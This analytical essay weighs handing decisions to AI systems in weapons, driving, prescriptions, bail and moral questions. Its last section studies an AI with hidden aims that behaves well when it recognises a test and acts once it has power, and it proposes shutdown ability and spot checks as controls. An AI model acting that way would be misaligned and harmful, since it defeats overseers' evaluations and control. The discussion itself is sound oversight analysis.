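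Davidovic argues that the abilities that make these agents useful, such as taking the initiative and interpreting ambiguous evidence, also make human judgement ineffective in the parts of an attack where the agents operate. She concludes that armies cannot justify using them this way in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, although she considers a ban unrealistic. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have progressed with such agents.

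Her argument is strongest where the commander has no time to read the original reports. The call workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores partly because they could open a family's records. An army could give its commanders similar access, though they might not use it during a battle. Human analysts also filter what a commander sees, so the AI's mistakes should be compared with theirs, not with the judgment of a commander who has read everything.

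### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on driving is far better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers the company's driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Such crashes are rare, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 39 to 99 percent. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less common.

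The researchers built the human benchmark from police-recorded crashes in the same areas. They included only the kinds of vehicle and road that matched Waymo's service, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drove most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates are about a third of all injury crashes. That adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the reduction at intersections would still be about 94 percent.

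The benchmark is average driving, including by people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. That matters more to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend than to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. The study was also too small to compare deaths, because the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven.

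Insurance claims give similar results. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92 percent fewer injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles than against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo employees worked on both studies, but the crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the claims data came from insurance records. Premise 2 therefore seems false for ordinary driving on the city streets where Waymo operates.

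Waymo's cars have done worse in some unusual situations. US drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children on or off. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by late November, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December Waymo issued a recall in the form of another software update. The district reported further cases, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board also opened an investigation.

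Austin's school police said that 98 percent of drivers who received one ticket for passing a bus never received another, whereas Waymo's cars kept doing it. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because an individual driver rarely meets a stopped school bus, while a fleet running the same software meets them all day. Even a very careful fleet would collect more than one ticket. But the failed update shows a weakness of shared software, because every car keeps the fault if a correction doesn't work.

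Waymo said that none of these incidents had caused a collision and that it was confident its cars did better than people around school buses. Many people pass stopped buses illegally, so Waymo may be right. Checking the claim would require comparing the number of illegal passes per bus encountered for Waymo cars and human drivers in the same city.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The company says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests came in at once that the staff could not keep up. Waymo suspended its service, and California's regulators began looking into the incident.

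Asking for help is a deferral rule, and it normally works well because only a few cars need help at any moment. A power cut leaves hundreds of them needing it at once. The break-even calculation uses a fixed value for the harm of waiting for a person, but here that harm rose sharply just when the cars needed people most. A company could estimate this risk by simulating a citywide failure and counting the requests each staff member would receive.

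These failures do not cancel Waymo's advantage, because its crash totals already include crashes in odd situations. But the totals leave out near misses, kinds of disaster that have not happened yet, and indirect harm, such as a fire engine stuck behind a stalled taxi.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. State law normally reserves this job for licensed professionals, but Utah can suspend some rules for companies that test AI under supervision. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

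The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, asthma and depression, as well as birth control and some blood thinners. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also left injectable drugs off the list.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in the patient's health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

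The agreement relaxes the checks in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so Utah had not yet delegated the decision.

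Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of only 10 percent of cases, which would be a much weaker test. If 5 of the 1,000 patients in that stage received a dangerous renewal, doctors who reviewed every case would see all five, but doctors who reviewed a random tenth would have a 59 percent chance of seeing none.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who skip it may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The American College of Physicians also objected to letting an AI system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

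The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said patients' health has often changed when he sees them after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Perrone reports that Utah has removed several drugs from the list for safety reasons, including one for irregular heartbeats.

The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch and that the system must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

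The board's letter describes what a doctor should do with a refill request, but premise 3 depends on what doctors actually do. According to Doctronic's proposal, doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about ulcers might catch more problems than the doctor it replaces. Neither side offered figures on how often doctors catch a problem at an ordinary refill, although the board's objection depends on that rate.

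### What the first results measure

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the system recommended it. At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and neither doctor would approve about 22 of those.

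The 97 percent figure is biased in the system's favor because only cases in which the first doctor hesitated went to a second one, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals the first doctors accepted, they would probably have questioned some. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has arranged an independent evaluation.

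The State of Utah's presentation *Healthcare AI* says that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That suggests most disagreements are ordinary differences of opinion. But the doctors judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If a patient on blood thinners did not mention a recent ulcer, the system and both doctors could all approve a dangerous renewal. According to State of Utah minutes, Smith raised this problem at a board meeting, noting that the AI can only be as good as the information it receives.

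Access to patients' medical records would help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require it and what information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is sensible because many doctors also work from incomplete records. The state has since said it improved the pilot's requirements on records and continuity of care.

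The system also passed 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would save doctors' time, but it could let through cases that the system now catches. Researchers would have to compare those two effects to know whether the change was an improvement.

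About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is reassuring but weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, even 250 patients without serious harm would only show that the rate of serious harm is below about 1.2 percent. The company also has to report only the harm it knows about. A patient who starts bleeding two months after a renewal will go to an emergency room, where the staff may never have heard of Doctronic and so may not tell the company.

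The benefits are just as uncertain. Doctronic says that not taking prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, so waiting for a person could harm patients. But three months in, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped.

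Yesil (2026) points out in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement with reviewers does not prove safety, and calls for rigorous trials before the state removes human oversight. Such a trial could randomly assign patients to the system or to their usual doctor, then compare hospital visits and missed doses between the groups. If the system's patients did at least as well, premise 2 would be false for these drugs, and the board would need a different reason to object.

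By October, Utah had already approved pilots by other companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One of the new pilots covers first prescriptions for acne. Results from renewals are a poor guide to first prescriptions, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis before a renewal.

### Feedback, reversibility and who bears the errors

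The three decisions differ in ways that affect how much evidence anyone can collect and how much harm a mistake does.

| | Weapons | Driving | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Slow and disputed | Fast for crashes, patchy for near misses | Fast from reviewers, slow or absent on patients' health |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Not a death | Not a serious injury | Often, if someone notices in time |
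| Range of cases | Open, with an enemy trying to cause surprises | Wide, but limited to chosen areas | About 190 drugs, renewals only |
| Who bears the errors | Troops and civilians, who mostly have no choice | Passengers, and other road users who never agreed | Patients who agreed to take part |

Prescription renewal looks like the easiest of the three to delegate, because the cases are limited and a doctor can usually stop a drug that turns out to be wrong. Yet the evidence for driving is much stronger, even though driving involves far more surprises than renewing drugs from a list. The main reason is that crashes are hard to miss and companies have to report them. Utah could close much of this gap in evidence by following patients' health after each renewal.

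In each case, the people harmed by errors are not the ones who choose the system. Waymo pays when its car injures someone, which gives it a reason to be careful. Responsibility is less clear in Utah, where the state has agreed not to discipline doctors for being the named prescriber on prescriptions the system renews. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Civilians in a war zone have the least protection because they usually cannot refuse, appeal or sue.

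Decisions about weapons also differ from one another as much as renewing a prescription differs from diagnosing a disease. Navies have long used guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The missiles are fast, look unlike almost anything else and leave a crew seconds to react, so waiting for a person could be fatal. A drone looking for one fighter in a crowded city faces most of the difficulties Sharkey described, and its operators can often wait. Reliability at shooting down missiles is therefore almost no evidence that a system can reliably find that fighter.

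An army could test a system without giving it control, much as a court can have a system score defendants while judges keep deciding. But the army would often learn very little, because when it holds its fire, it may never find out whether the man it spared was a fighter.

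## Whether good judgement is more than good performance

Comparing error rates is a good way to choose who should decide only if deciding well means getting more cases right. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that deciding well takes more than that, and that computers can reckon but cannot judge. If he was right, a program could predict missed court dates better than every judge in New York and still be unfit to decide who goes to jail.

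### Smith on reckoning and judgement

In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith described reckoning as the "calculative rationality" that computers excel at. He applied the term to both early AI programs, which followed rules of logic, and later ones, which learn patterns from data.

Smith's argument starts from the fact that computers work on representations. An entry in a court file that reads "failed to appear, March 3" represents an event that may or may not have happened. A program can combine this entry with others and produce a score without distinguishing the entry from the event. People who read the score take it to be about a man, but on Smith's account the program doesn't understand that he exists.

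To judge, a decider has to treat its representations as right or wrong depending on how the world is. Smith thought this required it to direct its thoughts at real things, tell those things apart from descriptions of them, and distinguish what is actual, possible and impossible. He thought it must also care about getting this right, because something is at stake. He defined judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", according to the University of Toronto, where he taught.

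Suppose the file lists a missed hearing on a day when a snowstorm had closed the courthouse. A judge who remembers the storm will conclude that the entry is wrong, because she cares about what happened and treats the file only as evidence of it. A scoring formula takes the entry as input and has nothing to check it against.

Smith concluded that no existing or proposed form of AI had judgement. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that he thought more computing power would not help, because the obstacle was how programs relate to the world. He did not claim that only humans could ever judge, but until machines could, he wanted people to use them only where someone was prepared to answer for every category, inference and piece of data involved.

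### Whether the difference shows up in decisions

Researchers could test whether commitment to the world leads to better decisions by planting errors like the snowstorm entry in old bail files and counting how often judges and a language model notice them. Some existing evidence supports Smith. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested often carried out flawed tasks, and Anthropic's models treated real organizations as simulated ones. The second mistake resembles the confusion between world and representation that Smith described.

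People get confused in this way too. Even the call workers in Allegheny County, who caught many faulty scores, seem to have been swayed by some of them. Smith admitted that people often fall short of judgement as he defined it. So if judgement matters because it prevents mistakes, his argument becomes a version of premises 2 and 3, and the answer depends on how often people and AI each make those mistakes.

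Suppose instead that a system with no commitment to the world made exactly the same decisions as a wise judge. It would still lack judgement by Smith's definition, but a defendant might reasonably ask what he would lose by having it decide his case. Smith's answer also depends on a particular view of ethics. Thomas Hobbes called reason "nothing but reckoning", and a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that does the most good, could accept a system as a superb judge because it was so good at reckoning.

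Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, offers a reason for keeping decisions with people that does not depend on their making better ones. She argues that a person facing life in prison, or losing coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserves to have the decision made and delivered by someone who understands what that means for them. She bases this on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are moral agents. A judge who reads out a program's verdict does not show this respect, even if the verdict is correct, because nobody has taken responsibility for applying it to the defendant.

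Susienka also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself has to keep asking whether the law behind it is just. If a program imposes it, fewer people with any influence over the law will face that question. A comparison of error rates would not measure this benefit of leaving sentencing to judges, because it concerns whether a society changes its rules.

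Her argument is more persuasive for some decisions than for others, and she limits it to "at least some" with high stakes. But many courts do not offer the recognition she wants to protect. The bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied, for example, were usually over within minutes. A defendant there gets a human decision but hardly any recognition, so Susienka's argument is as much a reason to change those hearings as to keep programs out of them.

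Recognition can also harm defendants. If a program would needlessly jail 50 fewer people a year than a city's judges, keeping the judges for the sake of dignity means needlessly jailing 50 more people a year so that everyone can have a human decision. Some defendants might still want a human decision and others would not, so a court could ask them. Or it could have judges decide only the cases of people the program would jail.

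Susienka overstates her objection that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A judge's experience also consists of what other defendants did, and there is more reason to worry about a defendant with a 90 percent risk than one with a 10 percent risk. She is right that a formula leaves out most of what makes a defendant an individual, but a language model can take more of it into account, for example by reading a statement from his sister.

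### Hard choices

Another reason to keep decisions with people is that some decisions may have no right answer for a system to find. Kozlovski (2023) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on such cases in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* His example is a person choosing between a career in accounting, which offers financial security, and one in music, which offers artistic pleasure. After thinking it through, the person finds that neither is better.

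Chang argues that the two careers need not be equally good just because neither is better. Suppose the accounting job comes with another $500 a year, which makes it better than it was. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the improved job would now be better than music, just as one extra gram tips a balanced scale. But the person may still find that neither is better, which would mean the careers were never equal. Chang says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

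The same pattern could come from ignorance. Someone guessing which of two boulders is heavier will still be unsure after adding a gram to one of them, even though one is heavier. The $500 test therefore shows that the careers are on a par only if the person isn't missing a fact that would settle the matter. An AI system might supply such a fact, for example how people with similar tastes felt about each career ten years later.

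When options are on a par, more information does not help, and tossing a coin is not the rational response. The person has to commit to one, which creates a reason that did not exist before. Someone who decides to be someone who puts art first then has a reason to choose music. Kozlovski concludes that people should not delegate these choices. An algorithm could easily pick a career for them, but they would give up the power to shape who they are.

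Many important decisions, however, depend on questions that have answers, even if they are hard to find, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether a defendant will return to court. Kozlovski's argument gives no reason to leave those questions to people, and he accepts that systems can make some high-stakes decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

People also often settle hard choices without committing to anything. They take the first job that comes up, stay in their home town because moving is a nuisance, or follow a parent into a trade. Someone who would have drifted into accounting anyway loses little if a program suggests it. Kozlovski could reply that they still lose the chance to choose for themselves. That seems right, but then what matters is keeping that chance open. A system could do that by reporting that two options are too different to rank, rather than scoring them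 61 and 60 and recommending the 61.

The argument is also about people who choose for themselves. If releasing and jailing a defendant were on a par, the judge would be making a commitment that others had to live with. Another judge might commit the other way, and two defendants with identical cases would be treated differently because of who their judges wanted to be. Kozlovski extends the idea to societies, which may have to choose between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. That extension supports leaving such choices to voters and legislatures, but it offers much less support for the discretion of a single judge.

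### Facts and values in a bail decision

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Schneier (2025) separates questions of fact from questions of value, as many people would. Schneier argues that if an AI system is better at telling whether a tumor is cancerous, people should use it, because that is a question of fact. Questions about the right thing to do, such as what immigration policy a country should have, depend on values and should stay with people. Schneier suggests that once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them and pass the hard cases back to people.

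A bail decision contains both kinds of question. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will miss court if released, *m* the harm of a missed court date, and *j* the harm of jailing someone who would have come back. Counting only these two mistakes, releasing him does *p* × *m* of harm on average and jailing him does (1 − *p*) × *j*. Jail is the less harmful choice when

*p* > *j* / (*j* + *m*)

If needless jail and a missed court date are equally bad, the court should jail people whose risk of missing court is above 50 percent. If needless jail is four times as bad, the cutoff rises to 80 percent. If the court is instead worried about violent crime and considers it nine times as bad as needless jail, the cutoff for that risk is 10 percent. A program can estimate the risk *p*, and judges can check the estimate against what released defendants do, but no record of past cases contains the right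 values of *m* and *j*.

So Schneier's line divides the decision into two parts. If a legislature set the cutoff, every defendant would face the same standard. His tumor example divides in the same way, because a hospital that uses AI to read scans must decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one more cancer.

The line blurs when someone has to turn the decision into numbers. If a man arrives two hours late because his bus broke down, somebody has to decide whether that counts as missing court. Ranking patients by cost, as the health-care tool did, was this kind of mistake, because a choice that looked technical contained a value judgement about who deserved help. Fixed values for *m* and *j* will also be wrong for some people. Jailing a woman who is the only carer for a disabled child does far more harm than usual, even though her risk of missing court may be average. A program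 could pass her case to a judge, but only if it detected the problem.

Saying that people should make value judgements also doesn't settle which people should make them. Schneier gives no reason to think that judges are better than other citizens at weighing missed court dates against nights in jail. The people who live under a rule have a claim to set it whether or not they are good at doing so, and they would still have that claim however much AI improved.

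### When "not yet" runs out

Schneier uses chess to show how quickly a division of labor can change. People were the best players until Deep Blue beat the best human in the 1990s. For some years afterwards, a good player working with a good computer could beat either one alone. Now the computer does best by itself. An argument for human decisions that relied on the performance of these partnerships would have been sound during those years but would not be sound now.

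Arguments that rely on AI's current inferiority can lapse in other fields too, as the argument from ARC-AGI-3 did within about six months. A court that relies on such an argument could set a threshold in advance. It might announce that it will let a program release defendants if, over two years, the program makes fewer serious mistakes than the best tenth of its judges. It could require the same result on a separate group of cases that a panel had marked as unusual before anyone knew the outcome. Anthropic's refusal to power autonomous weapons also needs such a threshold.

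Without a threshold, people can easily keep changing the test. In the eighteenth century, they admired skill at mental arithmetic as a sign of genius. Once machines could calculate, people came to see arithmetic as mindless and looked for intelligence elsewhere. This change was partly justified, because machines that could calculate turned out to be unable to do much else. But someone who finds a new objection every time a system passes the old test probably has a different reason for wanting people in charge, such as dignity or distrust, and would do better to argue for that.

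Smith's argument is hard to classify here because he left open the possibility that some future machine could judge, but defined judgement by how a decider relates to the world. A system could improve its decisions indefinitely without proving that it had the right relation. Anyone who uses his argument to keep bail decisions with judges has to say what a machine could do that would count as caring whether the defendant was really in the hospital.

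### The case for handing over moral decisions

If inferiority is the only reason to keep decisions from AI systems, then superiority would be a reason to give decisions to them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) accepts this even for moral questions, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a personal guest post while visiting Forethought, a research organization.

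The systems would have to examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. Bentham's Bulldog points out that past societies tolerated slavery, torture or persecution, and thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible moral mistake. The essay's main candidates for such a mistake are the neglect of wild animals and, in future, of conscious computer minds, which could vastly outnumber people. The systems should follow moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, they should look for a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection, giving each view influence in proportion to its support, as in a parliament.

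Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AI systems advised and people decided, people would ignore the most important advice, much as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong continue to eat it. On this view, giving people a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

In the chess comparison, people know that Carlsen is better because he wins games, and both players agree on what counts as winning. But nobody has a record of correct answers to moral questions against which to score a machine. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether a system is better at philosophy than the best people, but that measures agreement among experts, which is also the weakness of TASTE as a test of research ideas. The essay also predicts that the right moral view will look "bizarre and alien", so the stranger a system's conclusion, the harder it would be for people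 to tell an insight from an error.

Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions that current systems do not meet. Before any general handover, people should have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are good at philosophy, and remain open to changing their values. The systems should also have stable preferences, the necessary intelligence, and a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company.

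On disenfranchisement, the essay compares the handover to electing representatives, who also decide for other people. But voters can remove representatives. If the handover came early, Bentham's Bulldog would ideally let people take power back by a legal process, which is hard to reconcile with the argument against a veto. People would be most tempted to use that process when they hated the systems' decisions, and according to the essay those may be the decisions that people most need someone else to make.

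### The dispute of November 2026

A version of this disagreement became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for Axios, cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive less once the evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer, and that the same should apply wherever AI does better. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but also noted Amodei's view that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse.

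Rivals had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

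Amodei replied on the day the report appeared that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had used nearly the same words about a gradual handover of society earlier that month. Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought more automation would often save lives. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product as everyone else. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

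None of the three men based his public position on AI being worse at governing. Amodei compared the question to autocracy, which people should reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Wang and Altman were talking about a future with far more capable AI. The heads of competing companies have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, so their words are weak evidence of what they will build. But all three defended human control with an argument that would still hold if AI performed better.

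Their disagreement is about when a delegated task becomes governing. An intensive-care unit with one free bed and two patients who need it faces a life-critical decision. Estimating each patient's chance of survival is a task in Amodei's sense. Deciding whether a younger patient should come before an older one requires a rule about whose life counts for more. A system that allocated the beds in every hospital would apply such a rule to the whole country, so many delegated tasks can add up to a policy that no legislature voted on.

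People could also keep formal authority over decisions but lose the ability to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Dean Ball of OpenAI rejects what he calls the "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably take over from people. He told a Harvard audience that, given what AI can now do, many would once have expected people to have lost more control by now, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He conceded that he would have to reconsider if companies run by AI started outperforming those run by people.

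### Competence and trustworthiness

A system can be capable of excellent decisions and still not make them for the purposes people gave it. Competence is what a decider can do when it tries, while trustworthiness depends on what it will try to do, including when nobody is watching and it has something to gain. Courts already treat these as different qualities in people. A judge with a good record still has to step aside if the defendant is her brother, because people would have reason to doubt her motives even if they trusted her skill.

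Ordinary performance tests mostly measure competence. Suppose an office thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a system has some aim of its own, which it would pursue only once it had real power. If the system can recognize a test, it will behave perfectly until then. An honest system of the same ability would also pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hidden aim after a perfect test is

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05

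The office has learned nothing about the system's aims, even if the test included 30,000 cases. If an honest system sometimes made mistakes, and so had only an 80 percent chance of a perfect result, a pass would slightly raise the chance of a hidden aim, to about 6 percent.

Greater competence makes the wrong aims more dangerous. A treasurer who wants to steal from a charity does more damage if he is good at accounting, since he knows which payments the auditors check. A more capable AI system with the wrong aims would likewise be better at choosing when to act on them. So even a very good record in bail decisions or diagnosis is not enough to justify giving a system wide powers.

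Bentham's Bulldog lists alignment separately from intelligence for this reason, and suggests two ways to get evidence of alignment. Researchers could see whether systems behave well when they have a real opportunity to misbehave, or study a system's internal workings to find out what it is aiming at. The first method works only if the system believes the opportunity is real. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic that people will eventually know whether they have aligned AI, partly because a superintelligent system with bad aims would by then have killed them. But that evidence of failure would come too late to help anyone decide whether to hand over power.

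Until better tests exist, an office can limit what a system can do, keep the power to switch it off, and check samples of its work without warning. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes requiring models from several companies to agree before anything important happens. That would help against one company's secret bias, but less against mistakes the companies' models tend to share.

People's aims are uncertain too. The judges who became stricter just before an election were probably thinking about more than public safety. But a judge with bad motives affects one courtroom, and colleagues, journalists and higher courts have long experience of how such people behave. Copies of one AI system would have the same aims in every courtroom, and nobody has comparable experience with them.

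This applies differently to a simple scoring formula, such as one that adds up points for age, charge and missed court dates. The formula has no aims, so a court only has to trust the people who wrote it, and anyone can read all of its rules on one page. It may therefore be safer to delegate to than a language model, even though it is far less intelligent.
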